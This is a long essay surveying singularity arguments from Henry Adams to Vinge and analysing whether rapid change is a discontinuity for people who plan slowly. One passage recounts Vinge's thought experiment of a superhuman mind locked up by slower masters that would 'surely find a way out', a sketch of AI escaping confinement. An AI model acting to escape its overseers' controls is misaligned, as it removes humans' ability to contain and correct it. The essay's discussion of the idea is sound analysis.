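# Whether a technological singularity is a discontinuity for people who cannot follow the rate of change

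## What it means for change to be discontinuous for an observer

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technological change, usually driven by minds smarter than human ones, outruns human understanding. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) identifies nine meanings of the term in the literature. Several describe a kind of growth, such as progress that keeps speeding up or machines that design better machines. Another, which he labels "prediction horizon", describes a limit on people, who cannot predict the future from what they know now because of rapid change or superhuman intelligence.

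Some writers claim, more specifically, that change could become so fast or so strange that people could no longer follow it. For those people, especially any who have to make plans, it would amount to a break even if every graph of the technology showed a smooth curve. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), expected the cause to be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes growth that stays finite but looks like a rupture to "unenhanced" humans, those whose intelligence has not been raised by technology.

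A discontinuity can be any of several kinds of break. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. He explains discontinuity as a turning point in history, a break in the graph of average intelligence because IQ scores stop being meaningful, and the inability of people beforehand to understand or foresee what comes after. Any of these could happen without the others. Eden also reports an objection from the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step need not matter more than earlier rises in complexity. Chaisson may well be right about that scale, but his objection leaves open whether the change would be a break for someone planning a pension.

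### Jumps, steep curves and singularities

A quantity jumps when it has one value up to a certain moment and a different value immediately after, with nothing in between. If a government raises a tax from 20% to 25% at midnight, the rise is five percentage points whether it is measured over a day or a millisecond. When a quantity changes continuously, however fast, the change can be made as small as one likes by measuring over a short enough interval. A car's airbag, for example, fills in a few hundredths of a second. A high-speed camera records it swelling steadily, but the driver notices only that it has appeared. A change is discontinuous for an observer when it is continuous in itself but so large between one look, or one decision, and the next that the observer experiences it as a jump.

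Change that happens in steps can also seem continuous to an observer. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone, but people often don't hear the steps. Ord points out that AI systems that help build their successors also improve in steps, which can last months or years. The smooth curve in many models of AI progress is therefore a simplification.

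In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does when it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. But Vinge (2005), in slides for a talk, explained that he chose the word for its more general meaning, a place where some regularity is lost, and added that nothing need become infinite there. For example, when a ball, treated as an ideal point, bounces off a wall, its position stays continuous and finite but its direction changes instantly. The objection that nothing in the real world reaches infinity therefore doesn't apply to Vinge's version. It has more force against *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), which defines the singularity as growth to infinity by a finite date, arguing that this is less ambiguous than the alternatives. Even so, that model may hold only for a limited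 time.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the moderate sense, machines design smarter machines, which then design even smarter ones. In the loose sense, ever more rapid change has unpredictable consequences. The claim about people who cannot keep up is closest to the loose sense, since it requires neither infinite speed and intelligence nor, strictly, self-improving machines.

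The metaphor also draws on physics. In theory, a black hole has a singularity of infinite density at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary of finite size past which nobody outside can see. Eden thinks the horizon explains the discontinuity best. Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and where what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less" is a matter of degree, so this is a weaker claim than saying that an observer can see nothing beyond the horizon.

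A singularity can lie in the measure an observer uses rather than in the thing measured. When Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916, his equations broke down at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the fault lay in the coordinates. Ord applies this distinction to AI. If the average time a system works before making a mistake approaches infinity on some date, an observer who tracks that time has a singularity on the chart, while one who tracks the percentage of correct answers sees it reach 100% on the same date, with no singularity.

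### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every two years is 4 times its starting size after four years, 32 times after ten and about a thousand times after twenty. It never becomes infinite.

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months, then 3 months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, however many terms one adds, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve through these points is a hyperbola. After t years the quantity is 4/(4 − t) times its starting size, so it has grown 4-fold at three years, 40-fold at 3.9 years and 400-fold at 3.99. Ord traces the example to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines taking over the work of speeding up computers. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed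 of the machine researchers, who then need half the time for the next doubling. Chalmers uses the same series but adds that the laws of physics would stop the growth at some point.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity, though. If the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …), their total grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity at a finite date. This series matches Solomonoff's for the first two doublings. Ord concludes that one cannot tell from a finite stretch of data whether a process will explode. He also argues that real feedback loops make a singularity hard to reach, because each round of improvement takes time and this "generation time" would have to fall towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that it can get arbitrarily close to zero.

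Human population is the standard real case. According to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), each doubling during the second millennium took half as long as the last. Had this pattern continued, the population would have grown past any limit within a finite period, but Sandberg notes that it departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that some researchers take such a date in a model as proof that the growth cannot last in a finite system and must slow down beforehand, while others take it as a sign of a coming transition. The paper also warns against being impressed by near misses. One model put a singularity in GDP per person at 2005, and the paper regards its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

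### The interval between decisions

Since nobody needs infinity for the claim about observers, a much simpler calculation is more useful. It is an illustration and not any author's theory. Suppose a quantity doubles every D months and somebody revises their plans every T months. Then T/D doublings fit between one revision and the next, and over that interval the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(T/D).

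| Doubling time | Growth between revisions every 24 months | Growth between monthly revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 times | 1.03 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 1.12 times |
| 3 months | 256 times | 1.26 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so the middle column grows very quickly. Both people live in the same world with the same technology, but in every row the one who revises monthly sees a smooth curve that rises by at most 26% from one month to the next.

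A parable in the Kurzweil Library's chapter has the same arithmetic. The owner of a lake watches for lily pads, which double every few days, and takes a holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. A neighbour who walked past each morning would have seen no sudden change, but the owner was away for seven doublings, so T/D was 7 and the pads had multiplied 128-fold.

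With a constant doubling time, the growth factor is the same in every planning cycle. A planner who revises every two years and faces a six-month doubling time sees a 16-fold increase at this revision, the next one, and the one thirty years from now. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't determine a date when change becomes a break.

The doubling time may also shrink. On the four-year hyperbola, the planner with a two-year cycle first faces a fourfold rise between revisions 32 months before the end date, while the person who revises monthly first faces one about 40 days before it. These thresholds arrive more than two years apart on the same curve, so a date for the discontinuity means little unless the observer is specified. A shrinking doubling time can matter even without a singularity. Ord sketches a path on which AI research speeds up as machines take over from people, settles at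 a faster but constant exponential rate, and finally levels off. On such a path, the growth factor between revisions rises from one steady value to a higher one, and it could exceed a slow institution's limit for as long as the fast phase lasts.

The observer may also slow down. If a legislature that took two years to revise a law comes to take four, a technology that doubles every six months grows 256-fold between revisions instead of 16-fold, even though its doubling time has not changed.

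The discontinuity may instead depend on reaching an absolute level. The lily pads multiplied 128-fold over many earlier periods of the same length, and the owner lost nothing, because the fish die only when the lake is full. Sandberg describes a version of this that requires no acceleration, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People are poor at telling one less-than-human ability from another, so they see little progress until it enters the fairly narrow human range, which it then seems to pass through very quickly.

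The formula accounts only for speed. Looking more often helps an observer follow a fast process, but it would do little for someone who looks every day and cannot understand what is there. Claims about minds far beyond human ones depend mostly on this difficulty of understanding.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument from incomprehension to failed plans goes like this:

1. At some point people will be unable to follow technological change.
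2. What people cannot follow, they cannot predict.
3. What they cannot predict, they cannot plan for.
4. So for the purposes of planning, the change is a discontinuity, whatever the shape of the underlying curve.

Following a change means understanding it as it happens, predicting it means foreseeing it, and responding to it means acting in time. Response time is how long a person or institution takes to notice a change, decide what to do and act. Any of these abilities can fail without the others. Because they often go together, the argument that a singularity is a discontinuity for people who cannot follow the change seems stronger than it is.

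Better tools might let people keep following the change. Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise human intelligence, would let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) accepts that insiders could feed information to outsiders in slow motion, but argues that the capacity of a human brain is bounded and that the artificial part of an augmented brain would grow until the biological part was superfluous. On this account, a society of rising intelligence might come to look like noise to outsiders. They would then be completely unable to follow the change, but if they lost track of it gradually, it is not obvious that they would experience a discontinuity.

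The step from following to predicting is weaker, because a person can do either without the other. The lake owner followed nothing while he was away, but he could have used the doubling time to calculate the day the lake would fill. A roulette player can follow every spin without being able to predict any of them.

People can plan for events they cannot predict. Householders insure against fires, and governments keep reserves for emergencies they cannot name. Vinge (2007) gives this little attention in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He writes that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, and that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical, but a definition is not enough to establish that. His 2005 slides give a different and more testable reason. They distinguish a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard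 takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He calls the hard takeoff "quite possibly beyond any rational planning", but saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft one. By this reasoning, whether people can plan depends mostly on the speed of the transition, whereas the flatworm comparison implies that a slower transition should help very little with what lies beyond it.

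The conclusion could also be true even if the steps leading to it are false. Suppose a town needs two days to evacuate but receives a perfect flood forecast only six hours ahead. Its engineers may follow the rising water and correctly predict when the flood will arrive, but the town's plans still fail because evacuation takes too long.

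## Early arguments that change would outrun people, 1909 to 1985

Vinge later combined two ideas that are much older than his essay. One is that the curve of progress itself breaks at some date, and the other is that people can absorb only so much change in a given time. *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, by the American historian Henry Adams (1909), contains elements of both.

### Henry Adams's shrinking phases

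Adams took his model from physical chemistry. The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out how a substance passes between phases such as ice, water and steam when conditions like temperature and pressure reach critical values. Adams treated human thought as such a substance, with the pull of nature's forces on the mind in place of pressure and acceleration in place of temperature. He thought the turn from religion to mechanics in the age of Galileo and Bacon was indisputably a change of phase. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900 and assumed a "law of squares", under which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one.

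An Electric Phase would last a little over 17 years, the square root of 300, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would last about 4 years, the square root of 17, and end in 1921, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, and Adams put the end at about 2025.

Neither date is meaningful, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would end in 1905 if calculated in months, and in about 2073 if calculated in centuries. The sequence also never breaks. Repeated square roots approach 1, so the four-year phase would be followed by phases of about two years, 17 months and 14 months, and then by endless phases of roughly a year each. Adams ended the series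 in 1921 only because he could conceive of no phase subtler than pure thought.

Adams's remarks about people have aged better. He wrote that the average man of 1850 could understand Darwin but not James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist of electromagnetism, whose terms nobody could translate into the older ones. He also imagined an ape on the verge of human thought, trying to guess what would follow instinct. It would have hoped to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but would not have wished to become a mathematician. Adams thus described both a failure to follow change and a failure to predict it, decades before anyone blamed machines for either. Yet he also thought society had passed through its earlier phases "without fairly realizing what had happened", except in slow social and political revolutions. If people neither understood the change nor noticed it, it can hardly have been abrupt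 for them.

### World population and Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that had what Adams lacked, a formula fitted to data. In many species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. The three reasoned that people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature, which might make a larger population grow faster per head. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

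N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost the simple hyperbola described earlier. The typical error was about 7%. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, though the fit left a margin of five and a half years either way. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and added that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but be squeezed to death.

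For 1950, the bracket is 76.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives 73.6, so the formula predicts 2.43 billion people. The actual population was about 2.5 billion. The table extends the comparison, using rounded United Nations estimates for the actual population.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
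| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | about 8.3 |

Five weeks before its doomsday date, the formula overestimates population by a factor of about 200. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, whereas Sandberg dates the departure from the hyperbola to the 1970s. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell behind the formula before population did. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and dropped below the required rate in the 1970s, but population was by then so far above the formula's figure that the formula took about twenty years to catch up.

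Growth left the curve because people began to have fewer children. Women had about five on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the hyperbola as a loop in which more people produce better technology, which in turn supports more people. The loop weakened once prosperity stopped producing larger populations. He adds that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the average family to just over two children. Family size has since fallen close to that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

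This curve had a true mathematical singularity, but it gives little support to the claim about observers. Anyone with the formula could follow the growth and calculate the next doubling. Even the fastest doubling, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took about 37 years, so the growth never appeared as a jump between censuses.

### Von Neumann's remark and Toffler's future shock

The word "singularity" seems to have entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these made it look as if history were nearing "some essential singularity", after which people could not go on living as they had.

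The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and he does not say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. Nothing in the tribute shows that either man meant the word so strictly, though that meaning would be a good image for unpredictability. The remark does not refer to superhuman minds, and Vinge later objected that speed alone is not enough without them. Nor does it refer to people being unable to understand the change. A familiar way of life could end while everyone understood what was happening, as many farming families did when they moved to factory towns.

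Von Neumann's authority adds only limited weight, because his record as a forecaster was mixed. His friend Ulam reports that most of his guesses about the lead-up to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that his view of history was too exclusively rational.

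The journalist Alvin Toffler placed the limit in people rather than in the curve of change. He coined "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article and expanded the idea into the book *Future Shock* (1970). Kirkus Reviews (1970) gives his definition as the "shattering stress and disorientation" that comes from too much change in too short a time. This limit is physical and mental, and high intelligence would not obviously protect anyone from it. According to the summary in the Schlow Library catalogue, he thought physical and mental illness on a massive scale was inevitable unless society controlled the rate and direction of change.

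According to SuperSummary's study guide, Toffler cited research by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe as evidence. Their scale assigns points to life events, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for marriage, and adds them up. People with high totals were significantly more likely to fall ill, whether the changes were welcome or not. Toffler linked this to the body's automatic response to anything new and to stress hormones, and warned of the effects of constant overstimulation.

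This is real evidence about bereavement and marriage, but weak evidence about technology. A widow in a village where nothing has changed for a century scores 100, while an engineer who has to learn new tools every year may score almost nothing. A risk of illness that rises with the score also doesn't establish a limit, which would require a point beyond which people stop coping. Looking back on the book, Wilson (2019) notes that anxiety disorders affect some 40 million American adults, but that figure alone cannot show that the pace of change causes them. Gioia argues in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the exact opposite happened.

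According to Wilson, Toffler expected specialism to be one way people would cope. Someone who follows one field closely and gives up on the others loses track of technological change as a whole, but may still plan quite well for a career in that field. A society of specialists may therefore be able to absorb more change than any one person can.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Toffler's change came from ordinary human inventiveness, which gives no obvious reason for it to speed up without end. The British statistician I. J. Good had already proposed a reason. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

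1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

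The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further assumption, because "better" may mean only slightly better. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10% and each later one improves it by half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes about 21%. The argument also includes no rate at which new generations appear. If each took ten years to design and build, people would have time to study every one. And a machine better than any single engineer might still be worse at design than an industry of several thousand engineers.

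Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, gave an earlier version of the argument that shows why he expected large gains. Human beings had evolved in only a million years, a small part of the history of evolution, so he suggested that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then be possible at many times the expense, and a small further percentage increase would reach the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The argument assumes that what evolved quickly will also be easy to engineer, which may not be true.

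In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that he could not guess what principles the later machines would devise and that he expected them to transform society in an unimaginable way. Even so, he predicted that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. He evidently didn't think people had to be able to imagine the result to plan for it.

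### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), whose shrinking doubling times Ord took up, gave a rate for the intelligence explosion and asked how it would affect people. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* also separated three levels that Good had not distinguished: a machine about as capable as one person, one about as capable as the whole computer science community, and one many times more capable than that community.

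His model follows two quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The community grows as people spend money on machines:

dc/dt = R x.

R is the yearly spending, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to buy machines equal to the whole human community. The larger the community, the faster computers improve:

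d(ln x)/dt = A c.

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the squared term, a large community that doubles in size then grows about four times as fast. For any positive R, c reaches infinity after a finite time, at what he calls the "infinity point". He gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity point by only about 17 years. (Solving the equation again gives a time about a tenth of a year shorter for each R.)

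He estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. At the existing rate of progress, that total would fall to 100 million dollars by about 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity point at about 2036, provided that researchers have also solved the software problem. He thought this depended on a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

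On this path, the community doubles in a little over five years. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. A ministry that revised its plans after nine years would find the community almost six times its original size. By its next revision, two years later, the formula would no longer give a finite value.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that such infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid nearby. He was least sure that computing costs would keep falling, since each earlier advance had needed a radically new technology, and he had only faith based on past performance that more would be discovered. He therefore claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

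He used that factor to estimate the size of future shock. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. A person might need years to understand any one of these. A scientific community a hundred times as large could introduce them all in one year.

The estimate assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. Solomonoff thought this might be too low for machines, whose parts would communicate far better than human colleagues do. But it could be too high, because rockets and reactors take time to build and test, however quickly someone designs them. The estimate also measures shock by what one person can understand. A hundred specialists could divide up the year's inventions, though someone would still have to work out how the inventions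 affected one another.

Solomonoff did not conclude that planning would fail. He hoped that the machines could explain each new technology to people, and thought it foolish to use any technology that they could not explain. He also expected the machines to predict the results of social action much better, since they would have better models and more computing power. Prediction might therefore improve just as the change became hardest to follow. But he saw a limit, because publishing a forecast can change what people do, and some forecasts would become false once published. In other cases, any of several forecasts would come true if published, and a person, or ethical guidelines given to the machine, would have to determine which one to announce.

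## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds end prediction, 1983 to 1993

Solomonoff expected smarter machines to make prediction easier. Two years before him, Vinge had argued nearly the opposite in an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his first attempt at the subject in print. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the central passage in its entry *Singularity*. In it, Vinge wrote that once people create minds more intelligent than themselves, history will reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and people will no longer be able to understand the world. Vinge does not explain in the passage why greater intelligence should have this effect, but he gave a reason in a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

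### The simulation argument

The reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection solves problems by trying out solutions in the world. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than that.
2. People can try out solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.
3. Technology will produce minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds.
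4. Those minds will drive progress, which will include creating still more intelligent minds in still less time.
5. The result will differ from the human past as radically as people differ from the lower animals, and people will have to discard their old models.

Hares in a cooling climate may need hundreds of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person who sees snow coming can imagine being cold and sew a coat that afternoon. Vinge expected the step from human to superhuman minds to be about as large, with developments that people had thought a million years away arriving within a century, a ten-thousandfold speed-up.

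Vinge wrote that "from the human point of view" the change would throw away all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. He left that phrase out of the version he published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Without it, the sentence seems to describe the change itself rather than how it looks to an observer. He also called the runaway change "exponential", but if minds built better minds in ever shorter times, the doubling time would shrink, which is closer to hyperbolic growth.

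The weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth. When people began to simulate, they gained an ability that natural selection lacks. A mind that simulates faster has more of an ability that people already have, so the third step gives no reason to expect a difference as deep as the one between people and animals. Speed also helps only as far as the simulation is accurate, and a very fast mind might still have to wait five years to learn whether a new drug causes harm after five years.

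### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge did distinguish between a faster mind and a better one in his reply to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He called a human-equivalent mind running fast "weak superhumanity".

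At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. While the masters sleep for eight hours, the prisoner does roughly 900 years of thinking. They could not follow its thoughts as they happened. But the thoughts would be of a kind that people can have, so the masters could understand any single result with enough time to study it. They could also make rough predictions, for example that 900 years of work on a disease will probably produce better treatments.

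"Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at a much higher speed and asked whether a thousand years of living would give the dog any human insight. Presumably it would not, since the dog would only have more of the same thoughts. The example counts against the simulation argument as he stated it, because it implies that higher speed alone does not produce a new kind of mind.

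The NASA version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* concedes that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, a qualification that the magazine version lacks. A dog can't rewire itself, but a fast human-like mind could spend part of its 900 years studying its own design. Weak superhumanity might then turn into strong superhumanity overnight, provided that improving a mind is a problem that enough thinking can solve, but Vinge gave no argument that it is.

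People could slow down a machine that was merely fast, or ask it for summaries, but these measures might achieve nothing against a different kind of mind. Vinge believed that thinking about strong superhumanity would produce the best guesses about the later world, and he made several. He expected such minds to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to use human-level minds as components for routine work. These are forecasts, though vague ones, about a period he described as "completely unknowable" in a 1995 remark to *Wired*, which Elon University has kept. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), a literature review, likewise reads the 1993 essay as describing a horizon beyond which people can predict nothing. But Vinge wrote more cautiously in the essay that the event "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown" when it comes.

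### Why ordinary progress would not outrun people

In Ulam's account, von Neumann spoke only of accelerating progress. Vinge explained how his own idea differed in a March 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge said that if nobody makes or becomes anything smarter than humans, progress too fast for people to understand "probably isn't going to happen".

Vinge didn't say why in the interview, but the essay suggests a reason. If people could not automate hardware design, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. On this view, progress cannot run faster than human thought while people make every invention. In a 2001 remark quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he traced the unknowability to the fact that "the creative impetus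 would not be from us".

This argument is more convincing for humanity as a whole than for any one person. A hospital planner can be surprised by a development that specialists in another field have understood for years. People also do not always understand what they make. Engineers trained neural networks whose inner workings they could not explain long before those networks rivalled people at most tasks. Vinge allowed that ordinary progress might produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Such a glut could upset plans even if somebody understood every item in it.

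### The opaque wall

Vinge used science fiction as evidence that the future was already becoming harder to foresee. In 1983 he wrote that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he described an "opaque wall across the future". He wrote that writers had once placed their fantasies millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future.

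Vinge had run into this problem early in his career. *Vinge law*, a page on writing intelligent characters, quotes his note on "Bookworm, Run!", a story about raising intelligence by technology that he published in 1966. When he later tried to write something like a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write this story and "Neither can anyone else." Vinge explained that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

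Writers found ways around the problem. Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that one was a disaster that sets civilisation back technologically. In his space operas, he divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far technology can progress. The Long Now Foundation describes a third method, from his *Across Realtime*, in which the characters are sealed off from time and emerge to find everybody else gone.

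The wall shows that these futures are hard to imagine in the detail fiction needs, which is weaker than showing that nobody can know anything about them. A novelist has to supply a superhuman character's words and reasons scene by scene, while a planner may need a single fact, such as whether a city will still need sea defences. Readers were part of the difficulty too. Vinge remarked to Blaschke that neither he nor his audience was posthuman, so a future might make a bad novel and still be partly predictable. The wall also isn't evidence that superhuman minds are coming, because writers met it only after assuming they were. By 2005 writers had produced enough fiction about life beyond the singularity to fill an anthology, though that doesn't make the stories accurate.

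Fiction supports the distinction between a faster mind and a different kind of mind. *Vinge law* cites the novelist Larry Niven's observation that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character then solves in seconds. A writer with enough time can therefore portray a faster mind, but not one whose thoughts the writer is unable to have.

### The comparison with animals

Vinge relied on comparisons with animals throughout. In the 2008 interview he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing. Such a comparison would establish that people could not predict superhuman minds only if it showed that the gap between people and those minds is of the same kind as the gap between animals and people.

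The goldfish analogy is open to doubt because a goldfish has no language and cannot ask for an explanation, while people can write things down, divide a problem among thousands of specialists and spend a generation on it. Those abilities may be enough to understand anything, given time and a willing teacher, in which case the remaining human limits are mostly speed and memory. The analogy assumes that some ideas would stay out of reach however patiently a machine explained them. Nobody has settled which is true. Animals also had no part in designing people, whereas Vinge himself stressed that "we are the initiators" and could set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, although he doubted that anyone would know the right push.

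Later in the interview he gave a better version of the analogy. He suggested that Palaeolithic humans must have seemed extraordinarily fast to the animals around them, because people could learn new ways to hunt while prey had to wait for natural selection. Suppose a hunting method spreads in 50 years and the prey species needs 5,000 to evolve a defence. The hunters experience gradual change, but for the prey species the method arrives all at once. It makes no difference whether the prey understand hunting, because their defence takes a hundred times longer to evolve than the method takes to spread. The change is a discontinuity for the prey but not for the hunters, even though nothing about it is unknowable. How far this applies to people is uncertain because, unlike natural selection, they can respond in advance.

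### How the argument might fail, and how people might keep up

Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that thinking machines were impractical, and an August 1992 workshop at which participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than researchers generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would match the brain by about 2012 on the first minority's figure and in about 2058 on the second's. In a later interview with Reason, Vinge named nuclear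 war between states as the most likely existential threat that could prevent the singularity.

A slow transition would also weaken the argument. Vinge told Orban that if the transition took years, what people did would clearly affect the outcome. He was less comfortable with faster transitions and found a hard takeoff frightening, though most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. In support of the possibility, he mentioned the Slammer computer worm, which had reached nearly all vulnerable machines within about 20 minutes. But the worm only copied itself, so it shows how fast software can spread over a network, not how fast a mind can become smarter.

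Vinge thought people might see signs that the singularity was approaching, even if they could not foresee the event itself. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work. He also thought that radical ideas now entered the culture in about eighteen months, compared with decades when he began writing, though he joked that his imagination might just be ageing. He wrote that the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

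His third qualification was intelligence amplification. He thought improving people would very likely be much easier than creating an artificial mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He proposed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, networks that make a group more capable than its members, and eventually direct links to the brain. In 2008 he said that if people became smarter along the way, the unintelligibility might be "a moot point". The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him much the same in 1982.

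Amplification would help people follow the change but not necessarily predict it. Expecting to be clever enough in 2025 to understand the world of 2025 did not help anyone describe that world in 1993. Amplification also would not help people who remained unamplified, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* reports a reader's warning that it could create "a rather sinister elite".

### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

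Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within the next thirty. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. More than a dozen years after the essay, he told Reason magazine that he stood by it.

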